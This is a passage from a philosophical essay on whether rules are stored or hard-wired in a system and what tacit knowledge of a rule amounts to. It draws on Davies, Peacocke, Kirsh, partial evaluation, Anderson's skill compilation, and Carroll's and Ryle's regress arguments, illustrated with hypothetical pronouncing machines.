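This difference shows up when she gains or loses an ability. If she has one disposition for each word, then after learning "Fa" and "Gb" she should be able to understand "Ga" and "Fb" without further teaching. If an injury destroys what she knows about the name "a", she should stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it and no others. If she has a hundred separate dispositions, there is no reason to expect her to gain or lose sentences in these groups. Quine's question therefore has an answer that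 doesn't depend on what she ordinarily says or whether she can state any rules.

### A common cause for 25 strings

Martin Davies turned Evans's proposal into a condition on a system's internal causes. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) quotes his 1990 statement of it. If several input-output pairs share a pattern, and a component in the system acts as "a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions", then the process is what Davies calls *causally systematic* relative to that pattern. Davies also required that the inputs and outputs represent something. This excludes Kepler's planets, because a planet's position doesn't represent anything, even though the sun's gravity is a common cause of all its movements.

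In the pronouncing machine, each letter rule applies to 25 strings, and each string depends on three rules. On this view, a machine tacitly knows the 15 letter rules if its internal causes have the same arrangement, with one component that helps produce all the B strings, another that helps produce all the strings with A in the middle, and so on.

The shared component has to be specific to the pattern. All four machines send every sound through one loudspeaker, so the loudspeaker is a common cause of the B strings, but it is equally a cause of the other 100. The search process in the string-table machine is also common to every string, so neither it nor the loudspeaker would give that machine a rule about B.

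Suppose a mechanic cuts the B circuit in the converter machine. The machine then fails on the first sound of 25 strings and pronounces the other 100 correctly. Erasing the B entry in the rule table affects the same 25 strings. Damaging the BAT entry in the string table, or the BAT circuit in the string-response machine, affects only BAT. If the components for both B and A fail, a machine with letter rules mispronounces 45 strings (25 that begin with B plus 25 with A in the middle, minus the five that have both), whereas a machine with whole-string items mispronounces only two strings when two items fail.

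Learning would follow the same pattern. A converter machine that started empty, formed its circuits from examples and had heard only BAT and MOP would have circuits for six letters, so it could also pronounce BAP, BOT, BOP, MAT, MAP and MOT. A string-response machine that started empty and had the same training could pronounce only the two strings it had heard.

The prediction also applies to other systems whose inputs and outputs have meaning. Davies doubted that neural networks with distributed representations could meet his condition, but Budding argues that current language models can meet a slightly weaker version of it.

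### When the damage misleads

A pattern of losses is evidence of a common cause, but Davies noticed that the evidence can mislead. He imagined a speaker who has the list theory, with the meanings of the hundred sentences stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. The cells need two kinds of nutrient, and the supply is laid out so that a failure disables a whole group of cells. An injury to the supply can therefore make her lose all the sentences with one name, as if she had lost a rule for that name, even though she never had one.

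The string-response machine could be wired in a similar way, with 15 power lines, one for each letter, and each of its 125 circuits needing power from three of them. If the B line fails, the machine stops responding to exactly the 25 strings that begin with B. Yet the line contributes nothing to how B sounds, since it would supply the same power if the recordings for those strings began with /v/ instead. Davies said of his own case that the power supply isn't sensitive to the information in the cells.

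He therefore considered revision as well as loss. Changing the sound for B to /v/ takes one new circuit in the converter machine, but adjusting a power line in the string-response machine cannot make that change.

Revision also helps to separate the second theory of Evans's language, which has 21 rules, from the third, which has 20. Davies asks in the title of his 1987 paper whether this five percent difference can matter. Losing a word affects ten sentences on either theory. But a speaker with the second theory could change how she combines names with predicates by revising its separate combining rule, whereas a speaker with the third would have to revise ten rules. Two versions of the converter machine would differ in the same way. In the first, a sequencer plays the three sounds in order, and in the second, each circuit times its own sound. To make the machine pronounce strings backwards,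 the owner would have to change one sequencer in the first version and ten consonant circuits in the second.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the worry that revision could mislead too, which does seem possible. Suppose an engineer adds a copying device to the string-table machine. When she changes the first sound of one B entry, the device makes the same change in the other 24. One edit now alters 25 pronunciations, as it would in the rule-table machine. But the device is idle whenever the machine is pronouncing a string, and she could remove it without changing any output. If she also installed the 15 power lines, the machine would respond to both damage and revision as if it used the letter rules.

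Davies can reply that his condition concerns the parts that produce the outputs, and that loss and revision are only evidence about those parts. An engineer who traces the route from the keys to the loudspeaker will find no component that supplies the first sound of every B string. The reply works for this machine, but it also makes the account depend on the idea of a component that is sensitive to information. The post is right that Davies doesn't provide a full theory of that.

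### Axioms and rules of inference

The rule table and the converter both pass Davies's test, although only the table contains an entry that another process reads. Davies explains this by comparing two ways of setting out a formal theory. The first includes an axiom that every string with B as its first letter begins with the sound /b/. General rules of logic then let us conclude that BAT begins with /b/ from the premise that its first letter is B. The second replaces the axiom with a special rule of inference that takes us directly from "this string has B as its first letter" to "this string begins with /b/". Both theories give the right result for all 25 strings, and in each, a single item is responsible for those results.

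The rule-table machine resembles the theory with the axiom. Its search process, like the rules of logic, isn't about B in particular, and it needs the entry to get from the letter to the sound. The converter machine resembles the theory with the special rule of inference, because the B circuit gets from the letter to the sound by itself. Davies calls the first kind of system *rule-explicit* and the second *rule-implicit*. Both meet his condition for tacit knowledge. Budding uses "tacit knowledge" more narrowly, for something between explicitly representing a rule and merely conforming to it, which would exclude the rule table. The difference is about the label, since the table entry is a common cause of the 25 pronunciations either way.

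A stored rule is not necessarily a common cause of the outputs it describes. Suppose someone installs a table of the 15 letter rules in the string-response machine but connects it to nothing. The machine contains a statement of the rule for B, but erasing it would not change any pronunciation. A table could also hold 25 copies of the B rule, one for each string, in which case the rule would be stored but no single copy would be a common cause of the pronunciations.

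Christopher Peacocke reached a similar view through the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of explanation. Mallory (2024), in *Generative Linguistics and the Computational Level*, explains the levels with Marr's own example, a cash register. The first level is what the register computes, which is addition, regardless of whether it uses binary or Roman numerals. The second is how it represents the numbers and the procedure it uses to add them. The third is the circuits that carry out the procedure.

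Quine's question is better suited to a level of description between the first two. At the first level all four pronouncing machines are the same, since they compute the same function. At the second they are all different, and even two rule-table machines would differ if one searched from the top and the other from the bottom. Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, proposed an intermediate level, which he called *level 1.5*. A description at this level specifies which information a system draws on to compute a function, but not the procedure it uses. The rule-table machine and the converter machine are alike at level 1.5 because both draw on 15 letter rules, and the two whole-string machines are alike because each draws on 125 separate items. Peacocke calls the parts that take a system from one meaningful state to another *transition mediators*. A transition mediator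 may be a circuit, or an entry together with the process that reads it.

The rules of a real language's grammar are much harder to match with parts of a system than letter rules are. In the kind of grammar that Mallory discusses, a derivation of "the cat likes the dog" first joins "the" to "dog", then adds "likes", and finally adds "the cat". A listener hears "the cat" first, so she can't be following these steps in this order. Level 1.5 partly resolves this difficulty because it doesn't require the system to follow the order in which a linguist derives a sentence, but it still requires some part of the system to draw on each rule.

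Mallory also considers the proposal that the grammar is a separate data structure that the listener's sentence-processing system uses, so that it would count as stored information. He thinks this proposal, like the other attempts at reconciliation he examines, gives up something central to Chomsky's kind of linguistics. According to *Psychosyntax*, an introduction to a book on the place of grammar in the mind, there is no consensus on whether Chomsky's programme is coherent, despite the efforts of Davies and Peacocke to clarify it. They explain what it would take for a speaker to know a grammar tacitly, but whether any speaker does is an empirical question.

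### What an explanation may cite

On this view, "the machine said /b/ because it had the information that B is pronounced /b/" is a legitimate explanation for either general machine. This means that one component was responsible for this sound and would have been responsible for it in the other 24 strings. That is true of both the table entry and the converter, but not of the string-response machine, even though it makes the same sound. Any information cited to explain the string-response machine's output should be about the whole string BAT.

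On this view, whether the rule is stored is a further fact about the mechanism. If both machines have HOW printers, both printers can print "B is pronounced /b/" as the reason for the first sound of BAT, but only the rule-table machine's printer should add that the machine looked the rule up.

Cummins would object to calling the converter's rule knowledge, but he needed a way to tell which rule a machine executes when it has no program text, and Davies's condition provides one. The converter machine executes 15 letter rules because it has a separate internal cause for each letter rule, while the string-response machine executes 125 whole-string rules because it has a separate cause for each string. Fodor's requirement of explicit representation doesn't conflict with Davies's condition either, since he didn't extend it to the rules that lead from one thought to another.

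However, the condition is stricter than Cummins's notion of inexplicit information. MYCIN's strategy of working from the general to the specific lay in the order of the conditions in its rules. It seems that no single component was responsible for it, and reversing it would have required rewriting many rules. By Davies's standard, MYCIN didn't tacitly know its strategy. In NEOMYCIN, where separate rules govern the order of work, one rule can be a common cause of the program's choices across many diseases.

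### Whether this is knowledge

Many philosophers are unhappy with the word "knowledge" here. Stephen Stich observed in 1971 that people who know something have usually thought of it at some time, will say so if someone asks, and can at least understand a statement of it. Speakers meet none of these conditions for most rules of grammar. Thomas Nagel had argued in 1969 that speakers often recognise a rule as correct "from the inside" when someone states it, much as a patient in psychoanalysis may come to recognise an unconscious motive. But Stich doubted that speakers would have this kind of recognition for the abstract and technical rules that linguists propose.

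Davies accepted much of this and himself listed three differences between tacit and ordinary knowledge. Tacit knowledge isn't accessible to consciousness, it involves concepts that the person has only tacitly, and it is cut off from the person's other knowledge. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that such a state has nothing to do with reasons or justification, and so isn't any form of knowledge. It also doubts that Davies's components could meet Ramsey's job description challenge, which requires showing that they are informational and not simply causal.

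For the purpose of explaining outputs, I don't think much depends on the word.

If we said only that the converter machine has a common cause for the B strings, and not that it "tacitly knows" the rule for B, every prediction about damage and revision would stay the same. The objection does rule out using the explanation to give the system's reason for doing something, as we give a physician's reason when we say that she prescribed a drug because she knew the patient had meningitis. A component that meets Davies's condition doesn't give the system a reason in this sense.

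Some philosophers, including Anthony Kenny and Michael Devitt, prefer to treat a speaker's grasp of her language as an ability, like knowing how to swim. This avoids crediting her with beliefs about syntax, but it doesn't answer Quine's question. Two speakers can have the same ability and lose different groups of sentences after similar injuries, and an account of the ability has to explain why.

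### States cut off from the rest of thought

Evans himself insisted that tacit knowledge isn't belief, because a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Susie, who believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide. She may refuse the soup, keep her friends away from it or serve it to her enemies. If she also believes that small daily doses will make her immune, she may take a spoonful a day. A rat that has learned to avoid a poisoned food can only avoid it. Tacit knowledge of grammar is like the rat's state, since it only helps a speaker to speak and understand.

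This is a good reason not to call the states beliefs, but it doesn't separate stored information from hard-wired information. The B entry in the rule table is as isolated as the B circuit, because only the pronouncing process reads it. An engineer could more easily give the entry a second use by adding a spelling process that reads the same table from sounds to letters, while the converter runs in one direction only. Davies's two theories differ in the same way. We can infer from the axiom about B and the premise that a string doesn't begin with /b/ that its first letter isn't B. The special rule of inference alone doesn't allow this step. But until someone builds the second process, the two machines have the same range of uses, so we can't tell from reuse across tasks which of them has a table.

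Evans's point therefore limits what an explanation may suggest. Saying that the machine "had the information that B is pronounced /b/" shouldn't lead anyone to expect it to spell, whether or not the information is stored.

### Too many rules

A common cause may also be too easy to find. The B circuit helps to produce all 25 B strings, so it helps to produce the five that begin with BA. This could suggest that the machine tacitly knows five separate rules for B, one for each vowel that follows it. Davies's requirement that the causes match the structure of the rules is a reason to reject that conclusion. A machine with five separate rules for B should have five components, each of which could fail without the others, but the converter machine has only the B circuit.

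Requiring a rule to match the system's internal structure doesn't exclude other rules that cover exactly the same cases. In the pronouncing machine, the second letter of a string is always a vowel, so "B is pronounced /b/" and "B before a vowel is pronounced /b/" apply to the same 25 strings, and one circuit is responsible for all of them under either rule. An engineer could feed that circuit a signal without any vowel and see whether it still responds. Budding gives a similar example of a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The network might fit a rule about ear shape or one about pupils, and pictures that combine the features in new ways could distinguish between the rules. Such experiments narrow down the rules, but there will always be others that differ only in untried cases.

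Crispin Wright made a related suggestion about meaning, that a theory could match a speaker's causal structure while describing only her sensitivity to the forms of expressions, and not to what they mean. Similarly, a theory about voltages would match the converter machine's 15 circuits as well as one about letters and sounds. Alexander Miller replied that if we accept a theory only when it gives the right meanings, then it is a theory of meaning, whatever vocabulary it uses. This reply is reasonable but limited, because in the machine the people who use the keys and listen to the loudspeaker, rather than anything in the B circuit, make the inputs letters and the outputs pronunciations.

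Balcarras (2023), in *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, argues for the most general form of the objection, against the view that to know a grammar tacitly is to be in a computational state with a certain causal role. He argues that any speaker who meets this view's conditions for knowing one grammar also meets them for many others, including grammars that disagree about what her words mean. If so, tacit knowledge can't give her words their definite meanings, though Chomsky's followers suppose that it does. Balcarras leaves open whether we should give up their claim or the computational account of tacit knowledge.

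Davies's account is of the same broad kind, so the argument also threatens it if we use it to settle what a speaker's words mean. The argument matters much less when we explain an output. Even if several rules fit the B circuit equally well, none of them fits the BAT recording, and the engineer can still predict that cutting the circuit will spoil 25 strings. But she can't claim that the causes alone single out one wording of the rule as the information the machine used.

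## The view that the line depends on cost of access or level of description

Cummins and Davies disagree about what to call the converter machine's rule for B, but both accept that it differs from the entry in the rule table, because a process has to read the entry. Other philosophers and computer scientists doubt that this difference is a sharp one. Some would treat it as a matter of degree, with information more or less explicit depending on how much work it takes to recover. Others think the difference depends on how the machine is described, so the same rule can be stored under one description and hard-wired under another.

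### Present on the page or ready to use

In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued for judging whether information is explicit by the work needed to access it. He argued that our ordinary intuitions about explicit information are inconsistent, partly because we model it on written language. Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005) lists the properties of written words that Kirsh had in mind. A word has a definite place on the page and a definite meaning, keeps that meaning when we move it to another sentence, and makes sense at once to anyone who knows the language. Words normally have all these properties together, so nobody has to decide which of them makes information explicit.

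Information can be written down in a system and still be hard to retrieve. Suppose a paper telephone directory lists 100,000 subscribers in alphabetical order. A reader can find Ann Smith's number in about 17 steps by opening the directory in the middle and repeatedly halving what remains. A reader who has the number and wants the name may have to go through all 100,000 lines. The directory shows whose number it is in print, which suggests that this information is explicit, but the long search needed to find it suggests that it isn't.

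Kirsh concluded, in a passage Steiner quotes, that explicitness concerns "how quickly information can be accessed", and so depends more on a system's processes than on its structure. On this account, to compute is to make implicit information explicit. Kirsh's example is the description "the cube root of 125", which determines the number 5 but is not explicitly about 5.

### Constant time

Kirsh counts information as explicit in a system if the system can recover it in *constant time*, which means the number of steps doesn't grow with the size of what the system has to work on.

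The number 391 can be written in decimal form or as the product 17 × 23. Reading the first digit from the decimal form takes one step, even for a number with 300 digits. Finding it from the product requires doing the multiplication, and for two 300-digit numbers the method taught in schools takes 90,000 single-digit multiplications. The first digit is therefore explicit in the decimal form and implicit in the product. The reverse is true of the factors, which are visible in the product but so hard to recover from the decimal form of a large number that some encryption systems rely on the difficulty. The last digit is explicit in both forms, because it can be found from the product by multiplying only the last digits of the factors (7 × 3 = 21, so 391 ends in 1), however long the factors are.

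Whether a notation is explicit depends on which information is in question and on who or what is reading it. A supermarket scanner can read a product number from a barcode at once, but the shopper holding the packet can't.

In a 2003 encyclopedia entry, Kirsh treated explicitness as a matter of degree, and linked how explicitly a representation encodes information to how much work it takes to recover or use that information. If it takes too much work, he added, the system may not represent the information at all, even implicitly. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but a program that contains only the rules would need so much computation to work this out that it seems wrong to say that it represents the answer.

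Applied to the pronouncing machines, the criterion surprisingly makes the hard-wired rule more explicit than the stored one, at least for pronouncing B. The rule-table machine's searches get longer as its table grows, and with a table of 10,000 Chinese characters, one search could take 10,000 comparisons. The converter's B circuit responds equally fast however many other circuits there are.

An engineer could remove the difference by giving each letter a fixed address in the table, so that the machine goes straight to the right entry. The machine would still read its rule from a store, but now in constant time. Cost of access and being stored are therefore different properties, and a measure of one can't simply replace the other.

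The criterion is also hard to apply to a machine of fixed size. A search through 15 entries never takes more than 15 comparisons, so its time has a constant limit too. We have to either ask how the time would grow if the table grew or choose how many steps count as immediate, and nothing about the machine determines that number.

### Replies to Kirsh

The computer scientist Robert Hadley replied in 1995 that Kirsh had not shown our use of "explicit" and "implicit" to be seriously confused. The directory example seems to support him, since we can say without contradiction that the number's owner is explicit in the directory but very hard to find there. Hadley also objected that requiring constant time is much too strict. Readers generally take longer to understand longer sentences, so hardly any English sentence would count as stating something explicitly, even though a plain statement is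 about the clearest example of explicit information we have.

This objection seems decisive against constant-time access as a sharp test. It doesn't rule out a scale based on how much computation access takes, because a long sentence can be slightly less explicit than a short one. But a scale no longer settles whether a system that merely executes a rule represents it at all, which is what Cummins and his critics disagreed about.

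Martínez and Ezquerro (1998), in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, look for a position in between, keeping a requirement about structure but treating explicitness as a continuous dimension. They appeal to psychological studies, including Annette Karmiloff-Smith's. In one experiment, she asked children who could draw a house to draw one that doesn't exist. The younger children mostly changed the size or shape of its parts or left some out, while older ones also added parts from other things, such as wings. On her account, knowledge that at first exists only in a drawing routine becomes available for other purposes in stages. This is good evidence that availability comes in degrees, but it doesn't follow that there are degrees in whether a process reads something.

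Steiner objects that Kirsh offers a theory of access where we wanted a theory of representation. He makes the same complaint about Andy Clark, who rates information on two scales, how easily a system can use it and how many different uses it has. The early stages of vision contain a great deal of information that the rest of the mind can't access. This information scores low on Clark's scales, yet it seems to be physically present and to affect what we see. Steiner also complains that the approach ignores the difference between information that a system *could* use now and information that it *is* using now.

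In Steiner's own definition, a system explicitly represents something at a given time if it contains a distinct structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content. The structure needn't occupy a place of its own. A pattern of active neurons can share all its neurons with other patterns and still be distinct, as long as no other pattern consists of exactly the same neurons. When the same connection weights hold many items at once, none of them is explicit, though Steiner insists they can still affect behaviour.

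Under this definition, the pronouncing machines seem to fit Cummins's view and not Kirsh's. When the rule-table machine retrieves the B entry, it contains something whose function is to carry the rule. When the converter's B circuit fires, the signal indicates that the letter is B, but nothing carries the information that B is pronounced /b/, and the converter's greater speed doesn't change this.

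### Statements and procedures

Cummins revived a similar argument from the 1970s. Researchers in artificial intelligence called a program's knowledge *declarative* if it consisted of statements for a general reasoning procedure to use, and *procedural* if it consisted of routines for particular tasks.

The declarative approach goes back to McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense*, which proposed a program that would draw immediate conclusions from a list of premises. Some conclusions would be commands, and the program would carry out any command it deduced, so even its actions would follow from statements. By contrast, Goldstein and Papert, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, held that intelligence depends on using large amounts of varied knowledge "in procedural ways" and not on a few general principles.

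*Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Winograd, 1974) describes SIR, a small program that Bertram Raphael wrote at MIT in the 1960s. SIR needed both stored and hard-wired information to answer questions. A user could type in that a nostril is part of a nose, that a nose is part of a person, that a professor is a teacher, and that a teacher is a person. If the user then asked whether a nostril is part of a professor, SIR answered yes. It stored these facts in lists. The entry for PERSON, for example, had a list of parts that included NOSE. But Raphael had built into the program what "part of" and "is a" mean and how they combine. Anyone could add a fact by typing a sentence, but SIR needed special sections of code whenever an answer depended on combining different relations.

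The declarative side could point out that a statement, such as the novice's belief that an unplugged appliance won't start, can be used in many ways. The procedural side could reply that a list of statements doesn't specify which one to use next, and that a program with thousands of them will waste most of its time on irrelevant ones.

By the mid-1970s, many researchers had stopped expecting either the declarative or the procedural approach to win. Winograd's 1975 paper on "the declarative/procedural controversy" tried to combine the two in *frames*, structures that hold facts about a typical object or situation and can have procedures attached. *Dimensions of Representation* (1975) discussed the matter under the heading of "tradeoffs". In this climate, McDermott (1976) told his colleagues to drop the subject in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. Rapaport's *Some References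 on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* (2001) includes a separate heading for work on combining the two forms.

One reason for the stalemate was that programmers could convert either form into the other. A programmer can replace any statement with a routine that produces its consequences on demand. She can also write any routine as a list of instructions and give it to an interpreter. The list is then data for the interpreter, as Cummins remarked of the chess program. If every system has an equivalent of the opposite kind, choosing between them can look like choosing a notation.

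### Building the table into the code

*Partial evaluation*, which Yoshihiko Futamura described in 1971, makes this argument more precise. Many programs have one input that stays the same for a long time and another that keeps changing. A partial evaluator, or specialiser, does all the work that depends only on the fixed input in advance, and produces a new program that needs only the changing input. For example, if a program raises *x* to the power *n*, and *n* is always 3, the specialiser can replace the program with *x* × *x* × *x*.

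The rule-table machine is a program with two inputs of this kind, the table *T* and the string *s*. Write *search*(*T*, *s*) for the pronunciation it produces. If the owner promises never to change the table, a specialiser can build a program *search*ₜ for this table alone, such that

*search*ₜ(*s*) = *search*(*T*, *s*) for every string *s*.

The specialiser goes through the search procedure step by step. The procedure would fetch the first entry and compare its letter with the incoming letter. The specialiser already has the table, where the first entry pairs B with /b/, so it writes the instruction "if the letter is B, send /b/ to the loudspeaker". It does the same for the other 14 entries. If it is also given the letters that can occur in each position, it can leave out tests that could never succeed, such as testing the first letter for A. The finished program then contains five tests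 for each position and no table. The specialiser has turned the rule-table machine into something very like the converter machine.

| | Search procedure with its table | Specialised program |
|---|---|---|
| **Output for the 125 strings** | Correct | The same |
| **Comparisons needed for BAT** | 22, if the table lists first consonants, then vowels, then last consonants | 7 |
| **Changing B to /v/** | Rewrite one entry | Alter the code, or change the table and specialise again |
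| **Adding a spelling program** | It can read the same table | It needs a table of its own |

Futamura was mainly interested in interpreters, which also have two inputs, a program and the data for that program. Specialising an interpreter to one program produces a compiled version of that program, which runs without the interpreter. An automatic procedure can therefore take the queen instruction in Cummins's chess program out of the interpreter's database and build it into the machine code, without changing any of the program's moves.

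Even then the instruction is in the computer's memory, and the processor has to fetch it before every use, so it is still stored relative to the processor. An engineer would have to build the chess program directly in circuitry to remove this last reader. At each of these stages, someone can look for a lower level at which something reads the rule, to justify calling it stored, or describe the system at a higher level, to justify calling it hard-wired. This is the best argument for the view that the distinction lies in how we describe the system.

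Systems that specialise themselves strengthen this view. Many programming languages now run on just-in-time compilers, which keep the original program, build fast code for the parts that run often, and discard that code if an assumption behind it proves false. If the pronouncing machine worked this way, it would not read the B entry while pronouncing BAT. But if the owner changed the entry to /v/, the machine would discard its code, build a new version and pronounce the next BAT as "vat". So the rule can be hard-wired over a tenth of a second and still be stored over an afternoon.

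Specialisation can also turn rules into a list of cases. A specialiser given all 125 possible strings can compute every answer in advance and generate 125 instructions, such as "if the string is BAT, play 'bat'". The resulting program gives the same outputs as the rule table, but it no longer has a single component responsible for the B strings. By Davies's standard, it has lost its tacit knowledge of the letter rules. If partial evaluation showed that stored and hard-wired rules are the same thing, it would also show that rules and lists of cases are the same thing, which is much harder to believe.

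### Compiled skills in people

Something like specialisation may happen when people practise a skill. In the ACT theories, which the psychologist John Anderson developed from the 1970s onwards, a person has a declarative memory for facts and a set of *production rules*, each of which carries out an action when its condition holds. Someone who has just learned a geometry theorem has its statement in declarative memory. To apply it, she needs general-purpose rules that retrieve the statement and compare it with the diagram, much as a search process reads a table. With practice she acquires new rules that have the theorem built in, so she no longer needs to retrieve it. Rules that regularly follow one another also merge into one. Anderson called the whole process *knowledge compilation*.

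Anderson's 1982 paper on the acquisition of cognitive skill quotes a student thinking aloud. At first the student recited a postulate about triangles piece by piece and searched the diagram for something to match each piece. A few problems later, he saw almost at once that the postulate applied, without reciting it. The specialised pronouncing machine discarded its table, but in Anderson's theory the fact stays in memory alongside the new rule, though a person may forget it through disuse. An expert can therefore have the same information both as a stored fact and as a rule.

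Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider's 1977 experiments fit the theory well. Participants looked for any of several target characters in a rapid series of displays. When the targets changed from trial to trial, the task stayed harder with more targets, as expected of a search through a list, but when the same characters were always the targets, their number came to make very little difference. Partial evaluation also depends on this consistency, since a specialiser can build in only what stays fixed. Participants also found it difficult to revise what they had learned. After 2,100 trials, the experimenters swapped the targets with the characters participants had learned to ignore, and participants needed nearly 1,000 more trials just to get back to their starting level.

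Compiled rules should also work in only one direction, like the converter. In experiments Anderson and Jon Fincham published in 1994, participants who practised a rule in one direction became faster at applying it in that direction than in reverse.

In 1988 Gordon Logan proposed a rival explanation for part of this evidence, which is that practised people stop working out answers because they remember them. In studies of "alphabet arithmetic", participants checked sums such as A + 2 = C. Beginners took longer when the number was larger, because they were counting through the alphabet. Practice removed this effect for sums they had seen many times, but new sums were still slow. They seem to have switched from a general procedure to something like the string-table machine, with one stored answer for each sum. Greater speed alone is therefore poor evidence that someone has compiled a rule. Improvement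 in only one direction is better evidence, because a remembered fact should help somewhat in both directions.

If Anderson is right, human learning regularly turns stored information into hard-wired information, and does so gradually with practice. But his theory relies on the difference between the two to explain the results. The skill becomes faster, harder to revise and usable in only one direction, and these changes occur together because the learner no longer has to retrieve the fact.

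### Whether the difference survives a compiler

Converting one thing into another doesn't show that they were the same all along. A freezer turns water into ice, but the difference between liquids and solids doesn't lie in our descriptions. The specialiser preserves the pronunciation of 125 strings but changes what that pronunciation depends on. Before specialisation, changing the B entry in the table changes what the machine does with BAT. Afterwards, even destroying the table doesn't affect what the machine does.

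A rule is stored only relative to a system, but whether it is stored is still a matter of fact. Once we specify a system and a period of time, it is a fact about the machine whether any of that system's processes reads the rule during that period. Similarly, a town can be upstream of one village and downstream of another, but a map settles the question once we know which village is meant. The question about the just-in-time machine seemed to have two answers only because it didn't specify the period.

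Read-only memory chips are harder to classify. Such a chip holds a table as a grid of wires. A decoder converts the code for a letter into a voltage on one row, and the connections the manufacturer made along that row determine the output. Engineers call this a lookup table, and the decoder would work equally well with any other contents. Yet each row is also a circuit that leads from a letter to a sound. If the keyboard had a separate wire for each letter, the chip wouldn't need the decoder, and the grid alone would be the converter machine.

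Unlike the converter machine, the complete chip contains a general mechanism for finding entries. This is true even though an engineer could turn the chip into the converter gradually, by removing the decoder one piece at a time. Any choice of the piece whose removal stops the chip from reading its table would be arbitrary, and the best description of the stages in between may well be a matter of convenience.

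## Why some information must be hard-wired

A specialiser can build a stored rule into a program's code, and a programmer can do the reverse by writing out a routine as data for an interpreter. If she could do this for every routine, every rule in the system would be stored as data that something had to read. An argument from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll shows that such a system could not work.

### The Tortoise's notebook

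Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise dictate three statements, based on a proof in Euclid, for Achilles to write in his notebook:

(A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
(B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
(Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook. But a reader could accept A, B and C without seeing that Z follows, so Achilles has to add D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Then he has to add E. When the narrator returns months later, the Tortoise has counted 1,001 steps and expects several million more. Each new statement is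 longer than the last because it has to refer to all the earlier ones.

According to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017), nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, though it is now a classic in the philosophy of logic. Achilles mistakenly treats the step from the premises to the conclusion as another premise. The Tortoise accepts whatever he writes down but never draws the conclusion.

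Achilles wants to show that the Tortoise *ought* to accept the conclusion Z, and it is hard to say what could show that. For a machine, the simpler problem is to explain what makes it get from premises A and B to Z at all.

### A small inference engine

Suppose an engineer builds an inference engine and gives it a knowledge base with two entries:

1. The toaster is unplugged.
2. If the toaster is unplugged, then the toaster won't start.

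The engine has one fixed procedure. It finds an entry of the form "if X then Y", searches for another entry that matches X, and adds Y to the knowledge base if it finds one. Here it adds "the toaster won't start". The procedure carries out *modus ponens*, the inference from P and "if P then Q" to Q. This rule is hard-wired, since no entry states it.

The engineer would like to have the rule in the knowledge base, where she can inspect it and change it. She removes the procedure and adds a third entry:

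3. From X and "if X then Y", infer Y.

Now the engine does nothing. Its memory holds the three entries just as the notebook held A, B and C. She could add a fourth entry, that the conclusion follows from the first three, but the engine would then store four entries and still do nothing.

The engine needs another fixed procedure, which we can call the *applier*. It finds an entry of the form "from these premises, infer this conclusion", compares each premise with the other entries, and records what each letter stands for. Here, X stands for "the toaster is unplugged" and Y for "the toaster won't start". The applier then writes out the conclusion, replacing the letters with these sentences, and the engine reaches the same result as before.

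Modus ponens, which was hard-wired in the first engine, is stored in the second as entry 3. The engineer can therefore change how the engine infers without changing the applier, which contains nothing specific to the word "if". If the engineer replaces entry 3 with "from 'X or Y' and 'not X', infer Y", the engine will stop drawing conclusions from conditionals and start drawing them by elimination. But the applier acts in accordance with a rule of its own: if the knowledge base contains a rule and entries that match its premises, add the matching conclusion. This rule closely resembles modus ponens. The engineer could store it too and build a second applier to read it, but the engine would answer more slowly, and the second applier would still act in accordance with a rule that no entry states.

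The general argument has five steps:

1. A stored rule affects the output only if some process reads and applies it.
2. That process acts in accordance with a rule for applying rules.
3. If the system also stores the second rule and has to consult it, some further process must read and apply it.
4. If the system had to read every rule before acting on it, each step would have to wait for an earlier one, and the system would never produce an output.
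5. So any system that produces outputs from stored rules contains at least one process that acts without reading a rule for doing so.

The engineer can store any rule she likes, provided that something else is hard-wired. The argument shows only that she can't store everything at once, not that any particular rule must be hard-wired.

Even a stored rule that covers its own application needs something hard-wired to apply it. In the late 1950s John McCarthy, who invented LISP, wrote a LISP procedure for evaluating any LISP expression, including the procedure itself. He meant it for people to read. It became a working interpreter only when his colleague Steve Russell translated it by hand into the machine code of an IBM 704 computer, whose circuits could carry out the instructions.

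### Ryle's chess player

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used Carroll's puzzle against the popular view, which he called intellectualist, that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule or maxim and then follows it. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but may still play badly, because he may not think of the right maxim in time or may not see how it applies. Teaching him more maxims about when to apply the others would not solve the problem, because he could misapply those too.

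In Ryle's version of the dialogue, the Tortoise is a pupil who understands the premises of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher keeps supplying statements that it does, and the pupil dutifully recites them. Ryle concludes that "the dull reasoner is not ignorant; he is inefficient".

Ryle's main argument was that considering a maxim is itself something a person can do intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of considering a maxim, no intelligent act could ever begin. He concluded that knowing how to do things can't be reduced to knowing facts. He held that knowing a rule of inference is being able to perform an operation, not having "extra information". He also rejected the suggestion that a skilful person knows the rules "implicitly", because someone could have any amount of such knowledge and still act foolishly.

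Ryle's regress supports a weaker conclusion than his address suggests. In *Acting Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) points out that someone who follows instructions already has to know how to do things like use a screwdriver, and takes the regress to show that at least some skills work without guiding instructions. Other skills could still depend on instructions throughout, except for the operations that the instructions call for.

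### Fodor's little man

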